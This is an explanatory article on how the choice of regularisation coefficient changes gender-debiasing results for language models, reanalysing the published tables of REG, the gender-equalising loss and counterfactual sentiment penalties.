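# How the choice of regularisation coefficient changes gender-debiasing results for language models

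## What is regularisation-based debiasing, and what does its coefficient do?

Regularisation-based debiasing methods aim to reduce social bias in a language model during training. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower a quantity called the loss, which ordinarily measures only how badly the model predicts text. These methods add a second term to the loss, the debiasing penalty, which grows with some measure of bias. A coefficient, usually written λ (lambda), multiplies the penalty. There is no debiasing when λ is 0, and increasing λ gives the penalty more weight relative to prediction.

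The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) classes these methods as loss-function modification and lists fifteen such penalties and losses. Two of them target gender in models that predict text word by word. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, penalised gender information in the model's representations of words; their penalty later became known as REG. Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, penalised unequal probabilities for paired words such as "he" and "she". Both groups used small recurrent networks, which transformers have since replaced, but the general method is still in use. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *FairLangProc*, include it in a software package for current models, and *ERM-MinMaxGAP*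 (2026) applies it to a speech model that recognises emotion, penalising the gap between the losses for male and female speakers.

### The model, its loss and its bias

A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. For example, after "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", "blue" is a likely next word and "refrigerator" is not (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *N-gram Language Models*). The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually followed. If the next word was "blue" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61; at 0.5 it would be 0.69. Training averages this loss over a very large number of positions.

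Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss on text that the model has not seen, and lower is better. Bordia and Bowman's model without debiasing had a perplexity of 62.56 on the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus made up largely of news text. That is an average loss of about 4.14, and it means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 63 equally likely words. An extra 0.01 of average loss raises perplexity by about one per cent, which helps in judging how much a penalty worsens the model's predictions.

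The model gives each word an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the model's other parameters. One can treat this list as a point, or an arrow, in a space with one dimension per number. Bordia and Bowman's model uses 400 dimensions, and Qian and colleagues' model uses 300. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar embeddings, so the embeddings reflect regularities in the text, including those about gender.

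In this line of work, gender bias means that words are associated unevenly with male and female words. In slides on their study, Bordia and Bowman show how to count these associations, using a newspaper passage about a country doctor. The word "doctor" occurs four times. The words "he", "son" and "uncle" appear within a few words of it, but no female word does; only a wider window includes "wife". Counts over a whole corpus give each word a score, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability near female words to its probability near male words. A score of zero is neutral, a positive score indicates a lean towards female words, and a negative score indicates a lean towards male words. In their sample of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, "makeup" scored 1.60, a ratio of about five to one, and "barrister" scored −1.35, nearly four to one the other way. The average size of these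 scores, ignoring the sign, measures the bias of a whole text, which can be the training corpus or text that the trained model generates. Most of the early results concern this co-occurrence bias.

### What the coefficient trades

The general form is short:

total loss = language-modelling loss + λ × penalty

λ sets how much the language-modelling loss can rise for each unit drop in the penalty while still lowering the total loss. Suppose a small adjustment to the model would lower the penalty by 0.1 and raise the language-modelling loss by 0.02. At λ = 0.5 the total changes by 0.02 − 0.05, a net fall, so training favours the adjustment. At λ = 0.1 it changes by 0.02 − 0.01, a net rise, so training does not. Once training has fully converged, no small adjustment can reduce the penalty while adding less than λ units of language-modelling loss per unit of penalty removed. Real networks seldom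 converge this neatly, because they have many possible end points and researchers often stop training early. Two values of λ can therefore also lead training along quite different paths.

Regularisation-based debiasing predates its use in language models. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) describes a "soft" correction for already trained word embeddings that minimises the sum of two terms. The first term measures how much the correction changes the relations between words. The second, multiplied by λ, measures how much gender remains in words that should be neutral. The experiments used λ = 0.2. As λ grows very large, the soft correction becomes the "hard" one, which completely removes the gender component of neutral words.

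*LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) shows what happens without the first term, in models trained to fill in hidden words. Training on a debiasing loss alone worsened their language-modelling loss by 12 to 56 per cent. Restoring the language-modelling term improved prediction and left the reduction in bias roughly unchanged. The ordinary loss therefore helps preserve the model's ability to predict words, and λ determines how much of this effect remains.

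### REG, step by step

REG relies on a gender subspace, the few directions in embedding space that best separate pairs such as "man" and "woman". Any single pair gives a noisy direction because its words also differ in ways unrelated to gender. For example, "man" is also a verb and an exclamation, and "grandfather" has a legal sense that "grandmother" lacks. Combining many pairs averages out some of these differences.

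Bordia and Bowman start from a list of gendered word pairs that occur in the training corpus, 15 for the Penn Treebank and 28 for the CNN and Daily Mail articles. For each pair, with embeddings u and v, they take half the difference, (u − v)/2. The half comes from the 2016 work, which measures each word from the midpoint of its pair. Relative to that midpoint, one word lies at (u − v)/2 and the other at −(u − v)/2, which removes whatever the two have in common, such as being royal or being a parent. They stack the half-differences as rows to form a matrix C.

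The next step is a singular value decomposition of C, which finds the direction along which the rows vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary next most, and so on. These directions are the right singular vectors, and each has a singular value whose square gives that direction's share of the variation. Bordia and Bowman form the subspace B from the first k directions, where k is the smallest number needed to cover 50 per cent of the variation.

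Finally they collect the embeddings of all the words that should be neutral in a matrix N, one word per row. The product NB holds the component of each neutral word along each gender direction. The penalty squares all these components and adds them up:

REG penalty term = λ‖NB‖²

A two-dimensional example shows the procedure. Let "man" be (3, 2) and "woman" (−1, 0), and let "king" be (2, 3) and "queen" (0, −1). The half-differences of the two pairs, (2, 1) and (1, 2), are the rows of C. Its singular values are 3 and 1, with squares 9 and 1, so the first direction accounts for 90 per cent of the variation and is enough by itself. That direction is b = (0.71, 0.71), and the male words lie towards its positive end.

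For example, three neutral words might be "doctor" at (2, 0), "nurse" at (−1, −2) and "table" at (1, −1). Their components along b are 1.41, −2.12 and 0, so "doctor" leans male, "nurse" leans female and "table" leans neither way. Their squares sum to 2 + 4.5 + 0 = 6.5. The penalty therefore adds 0.0065 to the loss at λ = 0.001 and 6.5 at λ = 1, which is more than the prediction loss of 4.14 in the Penn Treebank model.

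The slope of the penalty determines how far each word moves. With λ = 0.1, a learning rate (the step size of training) of 1 and the subspace held fixed, a single step moves "nurse" from (−1, −2) to (−0.7, −1.7). Its gender component shrinks by a fifth, and its contribution to the penalty falls from 4.5 to 2.88. The gap between its two coordinates, which represents the rest of its meaning here, stays at 1. "Doctor" also loses a fifth of its gender component, and "table" does not move. With λ = 0.01, the same step would shrink the gender components by only a fiftieth.

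During training, the language-modelling loss also changes the embeddings, and the subspace shifts because Bordia and Bowman update both N and C at every iteration. They report results only for a penalty on the input embeddings, through which words enter the network, so the rest of the network can still learn gender associations. Penalising the output embeddings as well raised perplexity much more.

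The published lists put "wife" among the male words and "husband" among the female ones. This swap does not change B, because it only reverses the sign of one row of C, and the decomposition finds the same directions whichever sign the row has.

### Penalties on outputs and on hidden states

Qian and colleagues left the embeddings alone and went for the model's predictions. At each position in the text they look at the probabilities the model gives to the two words of every gendered pair, and they average the size of the log-ratio over all G pairs:

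gender-equalising loss = (1/G) × Σ |log(p(female word) / p(male word))|

If the model gives "he" a probability of 0.06 and "she" 0.02, the log-ratio has size 1.10. If it gives "actor" and "actress" 0.001 each, the log-ratio for that pair is zero, and the average over the two pairs is 0.55. The penalty depends only on the ratio within each pair, so probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.0002 for the pronouns would also give 1.10. It doesn't affect the choice between one pair and another, so the model can still give words for actors a higher probability than words for members of Congress in an article about film. Qian and colleagues used a list of 223 pairs.

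The penalty used by Qian and colleagues applies everywhere, including where the context already indicates gender. After "the queen said that", for example, giving "he" and "she" equal probability would be a bad prediction. They leave a version that distinguishes such cases to future work. Without such a version, the penalty will sometimes conflict with the language-modelling loss, and λ sets how much weight the penalty gets relative to that loss.

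The same log-ratio is still used to measure bias. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026), a study of models that represent each word by several separate "senses", reports the average absolute value of log p(he) − log p(she) after profession nouns. An edit to one of its models lowered this figure by 0.763, or 39.7 per cent, which implies a starting value of about 1.9. At that value, the likelier pronoun is typically almost seven times as probable as the other.

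A third kind of penalty acts on the hidden states, the vectors that a network computes from the text so far and uses to predict what follows. In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) wanted a model's continuations to be equally positive or negative whichever person, occupation or country the text mentions. They take an opening passage that ends in such a word and copy it with that word swapped for another, for instance a male name for a female one. They run both passages through the model, average the hidden states of the last two layers for each, and penalise the cosine distance between the two averages, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96 and so a distance of 0.04. Multiplying either vector by ten doesn't change the distance, because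 the angle stays the same.

Huang and colleagues used transformers with about 700 million parameters, far larger than the recurrent networks in the other two studies. They first trained a model normally, then added the penalty while continuing training on only those training texts that contain one of the sensitive words. For a related penalty, they passed the hidden states through a sentiment classifier and compared the classifier's internal features, so that the model could keep differences between a baker and an accountant that are unrelated to sentiment.

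### Why coefficients do not compare across methods

The survey's table uses the same symbol, λ, for the coefficient of most of these penalties, which makes them look more alike than they are. The penalties have very different scales, and a value of λ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the penalty it multiplies. For example, dividing a penalty by 1,000 and multiplying λ by 1,000 changes neither the total loss nor the training run.

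| Penalty | How it adds up | Possible values | Coefficients reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| REG | Sum over all neutral words | From 0, with no upper limit | 0.001 to 1 |
| Gender-equalising loss | Average over word pairs | From 0, with no upper limit | 0.01 to 2 |
| Embedding distance | One cosine distance per altered passage | 0 to 2 | 1 to 100 |
| Sentiment-feature distance | One cosine distance per altered passage | 0 to 2 | 1 to 1,000 |

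REG is a raw sum over the neutral words, so doubling their number doubles the penalty if their average lean stays the same. The penalty also grows with the square of the embeddings' length. If every vector in the two-dimensional example were twice as long, with the angles between words unchanged, the penalty would rise from 6.5 to 26. The 2016 work on word embeddings has a measure that avoids both effects by averaging over the neutral words and using only the cosine of each word's angle with the gender direction. For 327 occupation words in embeddings trained on news, that measure came to 0.08. A REG built on it would need coefficients of a different order of magnitude to have the same effect.

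The gender-equalising loss comes closest to having a natural unit, because its log-ratios and the cross-entropy are both computed from natural logarithms of probabilities. But the loss is averaged over word pairs, so the effect of a given λ depends on the length of the word list. With 223 pairs, moving "he" and "she" one unit of log-ratio closer to equal lowers the penalty by 1/223, or about 0.0045. With 15 pairs, the same change would lower it by about 0.067, about fifteen times as much.

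Cosine distance cannot exceed 2 and is usually far smaller. Huang and colleagues found that averaging over too many layers made the distances so small that the penalty lost its effect, and partly for this reason they used only the last two. Their undebiased model of news text had a perplexity of 17.9, which is a loss of about 2.9. A distance of 0.04 adds a penalty of only 0.04 to that loss at λ = 1, but at λ = 100 the penalty is 4, which is larger than the loss itself. Training depends on the slope of each term, so comparing their sizes is only a rough guide, but it is enough to explain why coefficients of 100 or 1,000 made sense in one study and would have been extreme in another. On a poster about REG, Bordia, Wang and colleagues show that they also tried 5, 10 and 100, values beyond those in the paper's tables, and they mark a region at the upper end of the range "Model Unstable".

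Other penalties use different conventions. *Does Gender Matter?* (2019), on dialogue systems, sums the plain distances between the embeddings of paired words and calls the coefficient k. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* raises the gap for the worst-off language to a power p, so a gap of 0.1 counts as 0.1 when p is 1 and as 0.01 when p is 2. The worked examples of Pérez-Peralta and colleagues use a strength of 0.01 for a penalty on the model's attention weights and 0.5 for one that compares the average representations of male and female words. Because these two penalties measure different things, their strengths can't be compared directly.

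A coefficient does not necessarily carry over from one corpus or model to another, even within a single method. Bordia and Bowman drew up a separate list of pairs for each corpus, the vocabularies differ, and the number of directions needed to reach 50 per cent of the variation may differ too. A λ of 0.5 on the Penn Treebank is therefore a different setting of REG from a λ of 0.5 on newspaper articles. Qian and colleagues retuned the coefficient when they ran REG in their own model, with different embeddings and a different sample of articles, because Bordia and Bowman had reported that results fluctuate substantially with it.

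## How much did results move in the study that raised the problem?

In the small experiment behind that remark about fluctuation, Bordia and Bowman trained one kind of model on three bodies of text, with up to seven values of the regularisation coefficient λ for each. They had each trained model generate about a million words, then counted how often ordinary words appeared near male and female ones. The measured bias varied widely. On newspaper articles, it fell by a third at one coefficient and rose by a fifth at another. With a different way of counting, the bias at the first coefficient rose by 84 per cent instead.

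### The models and their texts

The model was an AWD-LSTM with three layers and 1,150 hidden units. This type of recurrent network, a common choice for word prediction at the time, reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read.

The Penn Treebank was the smallest of the three corpora, and its male words clearly outnumber its female ones. WikiText-2, which consists of Wikipedia articles, is twice as large and somewhat more balanced. The third corpus, of CNN and Daily Mail articles, had the most even balance. Bordia and Bowman kept only about 1% of its sentences to make training manageable. They tested λ at 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 on the first two corpora, but left out 0.001 and 0.01 on the news articles.

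Bordia and Bowman generated 2,000 passages of up to 500 words from each trained model, beginning each passage from a random starting point and drawing each next word at random according to the model's probabilities. All 2,000 passages for a given λ came from the same trained model. The paper reports no repeated training runs or margins of error, so readers cannot tell the effect of λ from chance using its tables alone.

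### Three measures and two windows

Every measure in the study starts from the co-occurrence scores of individual words, which are positive for words that lean female and negative for words that lean male. Bordia and Bowman score all words except gendered words and stop words (very common words such as "the"), so first names are included. "Katherine", for example, scores 1.78 in WikiText-2 and counts towards the total, although few people would regard its association with women as a stereotype.

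The printed formula corrects twice for how common each gender's words are. For each gender, it takes the word's share of all the neighbours of that gender's words, which already allows for their frequency. It then divides this share by their frequency in the text. Suppose a text has 1.5 male words for every female word, and "table" makes up the same share of the neighbours of each. Its score should be zero, but the formula gives log 1.5, or about 0.41. Bordia and Bowman may have intended a sum over both genders in the first step, which would remove the offset. If they computed the scores as printed, the results depend partly on how often the generated text mentions women.

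From the word scores they derive three figures for each generated text:

- μ is the average size of the scores, ignoring their sign.
- σ is the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread.
- β is the slope of a straight line fitted through the words, with each word's score in the training text on the horizontal axis and its score in the generated text on the vertical axis.

A β of 1 would mean that the generated text reproduces the gender leanings of the training text at full strength, and a β of 0 would mean that the leanings of the two texts are unrelated. If β is negative, words that lean female in the training text tend to lean male in the generated text. Bordia and Bowman removed outliers before fitting the line. They recommend β over μ and σ because, they argue, averages over a whole corpus miss changes in individual words.

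They computed all three figures with two context windows. The fixed window gives equal weight to the ten words on each side of the target word. The "infinite" window has no cutoff. It gives the words next to the target a weight of 5 per cent and multiplies the weight by 0.95 with each step further away. Only about 40 per cent of the total weight falls within ten words of the target, so the infinite window mostly measures context outside the fixed window.

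### What happened to μ

The percentages in this table compare each setting with the model trained without debiasing on the same corpus.

| λ | Penn Treebank, fixed | Penn Treebank, infinite | WikiText-2, fixed | WikiText-2, infinite | CNN/Daily Mail, fixed | CNN/Daily Mail, infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 0.83 | 3.81 | 0.80 | 3.70 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 0.74 | 2.23 | 0.70 | 3.48 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
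| 0.001 | 0.69 (−7%) | 2.43 (+9%) | 0.69 (−1%) | 2.32 (−33%) | not tested | not tested |
| 0.01 | 0.63 (−15%) | 2.56 (+15%) | 0.61 (−13%) | 1.88 (−46%) | not tested | not tested |
| 0.1 | 0.64 (−14%) | 2.30 (+3%) | 0.65 (−7%) | 2.26 (−35%) | 0.38 (−25%) | 0.85 (+98%) |
| 0.5 | 0.70 (−5%) | 2.91 (+30%) | 0.70 (0%) | 2.25 (−35%) | 0.34 (−33%) | 0.79 (+84%) |
| 0.8 | 0.76 (+3%) | 3.43 (+54%) | 0.65 (−7%) | 2.07 (−41%) | 0.40 (−22%) | 0.96 (+123%) |
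| 1.0 | 0.84 (+14%) | 2.42 (+9%) | 0.74 (+6%) | 2.32 (−33%) | 0.62 (+22%) | 1.71 (+298%) |

With the fixed window, REG lowers μ most at an intermediate value of λ. On the Penn Treebank, μ is lowest at λ = 0.01, then rises to 14 per cent above the undebiased model, about the level of the training text. WikiText-2 also has its minimum at 0.01, but μ then rises, drops and rises again. On the news articles, μ follows the same pattern as on the Penn Treebank but varies more and is lowest at 0.5, although 0.01 was never tried there. At λ = 1.0, μ is higher than with no debiasing on all three corpora.

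The same generated text gives different results under the infinite window. On the Penn Treebank and the news articles, every non-zero λ makes μ worse. On WikiText-2, every non-zero λ improves it by a third or more. For eight of the 16 debiased models, μ improves under one window and worsens under the other. For instance, the model with λ = 0.5 on news articles has the best fixed-window result in the study, but its infinite-window μ is nearly double that of the undebiased model.

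There is reason to doubt the infinite-window figures. As Bordia and Bowman note, scores should shrink towards zero as the window widens, because eventually every word has the same neighbours. But on the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, the training text scores more than four times as high with the infinite window as with the fixed one. A μ of 3.81 means that a typical word is about 45 times as likely near one gender as near the other, compared with a little over twice as likely with the fixed window. On the news articles, the two windows give nearly the same figure, 0.77 and 0.72. Bordia and Bowman don't explain why the jump appears on only two of the three corpora. The fixed-window figures are more plausible, but that is a judgement the study did not test.

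The spread σ mostly follows μ. With the fixed window on the news articles, σ drops from 0.68 to 0.48 at λ = 0.5 and reaches 0.83 at λ = 1.0. With the infinite window, it rises from 0.59 to 2.65.

### What happened to β and to perplexity

| λ | Penn Treebank, β fixed / infinite | Penn Treebank, perplexity | WikiText-2, β fixed / infinite | WikiText-2, perplexity | CNN/Daily Mail, β fixed / infinite | CNN/Daily Mail, perplexity |
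|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 62.56 | 0.29 / 0.15 | 67.67 | 0.22 / 0.29 | 118.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.34 / 0.35 | 62.69 | 0.27 / 0.16 | 67.84 | not tested | not tested |
| 0.01 | 0.31 / 0.36 | 62.83 | 0.20 / 0.14 | 67.78 | not tested | not tested |
| 0.1 | 0.33 / 0.24 | 62.48 | 0.24 / 0.06 | 67.89 | 0.19 / 0.22 | 116.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 / 0.38 | 62.50 | 0.31 / 0.20 | 69.07 | 0.14 / 0.20 | 116.19 |
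| 0.8 | 0.45 / 0.26 | 63.36 | 0.28 / 0.18 | 69.36 | 0.19 / 0.23 | 121.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.38 / −0.30 | 62.63 | 0.27 / −0.08 | 69.56 | 0.21 / 0.31 | 120.55 |

With the fixed window, β and μ are both lowest at λ = 0.01 on the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, and at λ = 0.5 on the news articles. At λ = 1.0, however, μ is higher than without debiasing on all three corpora, while β is slightly lower. Someone who relied on β, as recommended, would conclude that the heaviest penalty still helped a little.

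β also depends on the overall spread of the scores. The slope of a fitted line equals the correlation between the two sets of scores multiplied by the ratio of their spreads, so β falls whenever the generated scores shrink, even if the words keep their order. On the news articles, β drops by 36 per cent between λ = 0 and λ = 0.5. Dividing out the spreads gives correlations of roughly 0.30 and 0.27, a drop of only about 10 per cent. (These are approximations, because Bordia and Bowman fitted the line without the outliers.) Most of the gain therefore came from a general shrinking of the scores, which σ had already registered.

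The negative slopes at λ = 1.0 are harder to count as progress. On the Penn Treebank, the infinite-window β goes from 0.38 to −0.30, so gender bias in the generated text tends to run opposite to bias in the training text, almost as strongly as it had matched it before. Bordia and Bowman call this an inversion of bias. Selecting for the lowest β would favour this setting, while selecting for the β closest to zero would favour λ = 0.1.

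Perplexity moved much less than bias. On the Penn Treebank, it was slightly lower than the undebiased model's at λ = 0.1 and 0.5, and the largest rise was 1.3 per cent, at 0.8. On the news articles, it was 1.3 and 1.5 per cent lower at 0.1 and 0.5, and 2.5 and 2.2 per cent higher at 0.8 and 1.0. WikiText-2 was the only corpus on which every debiased model predicted worse than the original, by up to 2.8 per cent.

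### The text of the paper against its tables

Bordia and Bowman write that μ declines consistently as λ increases, up to a point beyond which the model becomes unstable. The fixed-window results show this consistent decline on all three corpora. Bordia and Bowman also report the same pattern for μ and σ with the infinite window, but this holds at best on WikiText-2, where μ falls until λ = 0.01. On the Penn Treebank and the news articles, both measures rise at the first non-zero coefficient.

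One passage in the study compares the results with the training text instead of the undebiased model. This makes REG look better on the Penn Treebank, where every infinite-window μ is below the training text's 3.81. But μ is also below 3.81 at λ = 0, so the comparison credits REG with a reduction that happened without it. Even this comparison doesn't favour REG on the news articles, where all four debiased models score above the training text and the undebiased model scores well below it.

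The paper also describes a trade-off in which perplexity rises as bias falls, and gives the intuitive reason that an unbiased model has to predict male and female words with equal probability. The results on the news articles contradict this, since λ = 0.5 gives both the lowest fixed-window μ and the lowest perplexity of the sweep. On the Penn Treebank, λ = 0.1 lowers μ by 14 per cent without raising perplexity. In slides for a talk, the two authors charted the effect of debiasing under the label "Perplexity-bias trade off" for WikiText-2 only, the one corpus where perplexity rises at every setting. The charts of β in those slides stop at λ = 0.8, which leaves out the negative slopes.

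The tables show little sign of instability in perplexity. The Penn Treebank model with λ = 1.0, whose fixed-window μ is the worst in its sweep, has a perplexity only 0.1 per cent above that of the undebiased model. The claim of instability more likely rests on the wider sweep in the authors' poster. The poster's bias axis extends below zero, so its score is probably a signed average rather than μ, and its curves cannot be compared directly with the paper's tables.

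### Single words

An appendix gives bias scores for 120 selected words from WikiText-2 and the news articles. Many of these words lean towards a different gender as λ changes. Of the 34 words from WikiText-2, 20 lean towards the opposite gender from the one in the undebiased model's text at one or more non-zero coefficients. The table gives a few examples from both corpora.

| Word | Corpus | Training text | λ = 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
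|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| partners | WikiText-2 | 0.85 | 2.27 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.17 | 3.22 |
| ambassador | WikiText-2 | −0.76 | −1.20 | −0.23 | −0.63 | −0.74 | 0.43 | −0.81 |
| cop | CNN/Daily Mail | −1.30 | −1.42 | not tested | −0.77 | −0.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| designer | CNN/Daily Mail | 0.73 | 0.80 | not tested | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.53 | −1.53 |
| crying | CNN/Daily Mail | 0.28 | 0.70 | not tested | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
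| prisoners | CNN/Daily Mail | −0.52 | −0.99 | not tested | −0.18 | −0.29 | −0.17 | −1.59 |

Over most of the range, the male lean of "cop" weakens as hoped. It reaches zero at a coefficient of 0.8 and then becomes a slight female lean. The lean of "partners" changes direction four times. It is female by almost ten to one without debiasing, slightly male at 0.01, and female by 25 to one at 1.0.

The appendix words are unrepresentative. All 120 lean further in the undebiased model's text than in the training text, and in the same direction, whereas the average score on every corpus is smaller in the model's text. Words picked for an extreme score at λ = 0 will tend to have less extreme scores at any other setting, even if the penalty has no effect.

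To illustrate the effect of debiasing, Bordia and Bowman print short passages generated around "crying", "fragile", "leadership" and "prisoner". The "crying" passage is about a woman without debiasing and about a man at λ = 1.0, where it reads, in part, "he discovered peaceful facebook remains when he was caught crying officers". But across all the text generated at λ = 1.0, "crying" leans more strongly female than it did without debiasing (0.87 against 0.70). "Leadership" goes from −0.74 to −0.99 and "prisoners" from −0.99 to −1.59, so both lean further towards male words. "Fragile" has no score at λ = 1.0. Bordia and Bowman caution that the passages are small and refer readers to the appendix for the full counts, but for the three words with scores, the counts at λ = 1.0 show the opposite of what the passages suggest.

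Bordia and Bowman's word lists for all three corpora put "wife" with the male words and "husband" with the female words. This looks like a slip, since the WikiText-2 lists and the lists in the slides have the capitalised "Wife" and "Husband" on the correct sides. The swap doesn't harm the penalty, but it could affect the counts. If the counting used the same lists, a word next to "his wife" would be counted as having two male neighbours instead of one male and one female.

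Some evidence suggests that the counting did not use the gendered word lists as printed. The method excludes gendered words from scoring, but the appendix lists a score for "wife", −0.92 in the WikiText-2 training text. Either the list used for counting lacked the word or the exclusion was incomplete, and the paper gives too little detail to tell which. Such an error would affect every row of the tables, so it would be more likely to shift the general level of bias than to produce the differences between coefficients.

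### Where "fluctuate substantially" comes from

In their abstract, Bordia and Bowman call their method effective "up to an optimal weight assigned to the loss term", with instability beyond it, and report similar conclusions on all three corpora. They never describe their results as fluctuating. Qian and colleagues used that stronger wording in a paper for a similar workshop, within two months of Bordia and Bowman presenting theirs at a student research workshop in June 2019. Elsewhere in their paper, Qian and colleagues say more mildly that REG reduces bias "for some regularization coefficient values".

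Qian and colleagues may have known of results that the published tables leave out, since they also worked at New York University and their acknowledgements thank Bowman for advice and Bordia for discussions. Their summary also differs from the earlier paper on amplification. They write that Bordia and Bowman's models amplified the bias of the training text, but Bordia and Bowman report mixed results, and their undebiased models have a lower μ than the training text on every corpus and with both windows.

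On the coefficient, however, the later wording fits the tables better than the original. An optimal weight with a decline on either side describes the fixed-window μ on the Penn Treebank and the news articles, but not WikiText-2 beyond λ = 0.01 or the infinite-window results on the other two corpora, where the best tested weight is zero.

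## Do other debiasing penalties and newer models show the same sensitivity?

Results change far more evenly with λ for the gender-equalising loss, which acts directly on a model's output probabilities, than for REG, which acts on its input word embeddings. The published sweep of λ for the gender-equalising loss is small and dates from 2019. Later work has mostly used other kinds of strength setting, and increasing some of these weakens debiasing.

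### The gender-equalising loss

Qian and colleagues trained a recurrent network with two layers of 300 units on 5 per cent of a collection of Daily Mail articles, about 8.25 million words. They tried six non-zero values of λ and had each model generate 10,000 documents of 500 words, about five times as much text as Bordia and Bowman used.

Their co-occurrence bias resembles Bordia and Bowman's μ but uses the raw counts of each word's male and female neighbours. The conditional bias version first divides each count by the total for that gender, so it depends less on how often the text mentions men and women overall. The occupation score uses templates such as "The doctor is a" and averages the absolute log-ratio between the probabilities of the male and female words that could follow.

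| λ | Co-occurrence bias | Conditional bias | Male words per female word | Occupation score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 0.340 | 0.213 | not given | – | – |
| 0 | 0.531 | 0.282 | 1.415 | 1.447 | 117.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.492 | 0.245 | 1.445 | 0.111 | 118.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.459 | 0.208 | 1.463 | 0.013 | 118.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.312 | 0.173 | 1.252 | 0.000 | 120.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.226 | 0.151 | 1.096 | 0.001 | 119.8 |
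| 1 | 0.218 | 0.153 | 1.049 | 0.000 | 121.0 |
| 2 | 0.221 | 0.157 | 1.020 | 0.000 | 123.2 |

Co-occurrence bias falls by 59 per cent between λ = 0 and λ = 1 and then levels off. Perplexity keeps rising, apart from a small dip at λ = 0.8, and ends 4.6 per cent above its starting point. Conditional bias is lowest at λ = 0.8 and rises slightly afterwards. These reversals are much smaller than the swings under REG.

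Part of the fall comes from the model mentioning women more often. On the first measure, the imbalance between mentions of men and women gives a word with no gender lean of its own a score of 0.35 at λ = 0 and 0.05 at λ = 1. The conditional bias largely removes this offset, and it falls by 46 per cent, compared with 59 per cent on the first measure.

Chance may also keep the measured bias above zero. If a word has no gender lean and 100 gendered neighbours, those neighbours will rarely split exactly evenly, and the log-ratio will have an average absolute value of about 0.16. The conditional bias levels off at about 0.15, so counting noise could account for much of the bias that remains from λ = 0.8 upwards.

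How large λ needs to be depends on the bias measure. At 0.01, the occupation score has fallen by 92 per cent, but co-occurrence bias has fallen by only 7 per cent. A researcher who tested only the templates might stop at 0.01 or 0.1, whereas the generated text keeps improving until about 0.8. This is probably because the occupation score is almost the same quantity as the penalty. Nothing in "The doctor is a" settles the person's gender, so equal probabilities barely increase the language-modelling loss. In running text, earlier words often do settle it, so the penalty conflicts with the language-modelling loss.

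How much a given λ raises perplexity also depends on the training text. Qian and colleagues also trained on a corpus that included a second copy of every text with the gendered words swapped, a method known as counterfactual data augmentation. On the original articles, λ = 0.5 raised perplexity from 117.8 to 120.3. On the augmented corpus, perplexity was 118.0 both with λ = 0.5 and without the penalty. Male and female words have the same contexts in that corpus, so the ordinary loss already pushes their probabilities towards equality and adding the penalty changes little.

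The penalty itself may not explain the smoother curve, because the two studies also differ in their models, the size of their corpora and the amount of text they generated. Qian and colleagues published only the best REG result from their own model, so the two curves cannot be compared under the same conditions.

### What perplexity misses

Both of these studies used perplexity to measure what debiasing costs. The transformers of Huang and colleagues show how much that can leave out.

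They measured bias in sentiment. They wrote ten templates for each attribute, such as "You are a/an <occupation>, and you", and generated 1,000 continuations of each template for every occupation, country or name. A classifier gave each continuation a sentiment score between 0 and 1. For each pair, such as baker and accountant, they compared the share of continuations scoring above a cut-off. The bias is the average difference between these shares over all cut-offs and all pairs.

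A larger λ typically reduced this bias further, and the general trend held across three sentiment classifiers. Huang and colleagues also measured relevance, the percentage of continuations that are close enough in meaning to the prompt according to a separate sentence encoder. This score correlated with human judgements (0.72). The table gives the results for the larger model, which they trained on news.

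| Penalty | λ | Perplexity, occupation models | Relevance, occupations (%) | Relevance, names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 17.9 | 17.9 | 14.3 |
| Embedding distance | 1 | 17.6 | 12.8 | 13.6 |
| Embedding distance | 10 | 17.8 | 7.3 | 10.6 |
| Embedding distance | 100 | 18.5 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Sentiment-feature distance | 10 | 17.6 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Sentiment-feature distance | 100 | 17.7 | 10.8 | 13.2 |
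| Sentiment-feature distance | 1,000 | 17.9 | 8.4 | 9.5 |

With the embedding penalty at λ = 10, perplexity is slightly better than without debiasing, but the model loses well over half of its relevant continuations. Even on only the articles that contain one of the occupations, perplexity just changes from 18.0 to 17.9. This is probably because perplexity measures how well the model predicts each word after a stretch of real text, which contains many other clues to the topic. In a short template, the occupation is almost the only clue, and the penalty has trained the model to ignore it.

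With the embedding penalty at λ = 1,000, the model wrote nearly the same passage for a sheriff as for a designer, about a new job at a car dealership or an online marketplace. Such a model scores as almost perfectly fair on the sentiment measure even though the text it produces is useless.

The results for names matter most for gender, because the list consists of 17 female and 17 male names. For these names, the sentiment-feature penalty at λ = 10 did not reduce relevance. The embedding penalty was much more damaging, particularly in a smaller model of 257 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The share of that model's continuations that mentioned the name in the prompt fell from 53.5 per cent without debiasing to 0.2 per cent at λ = 100.

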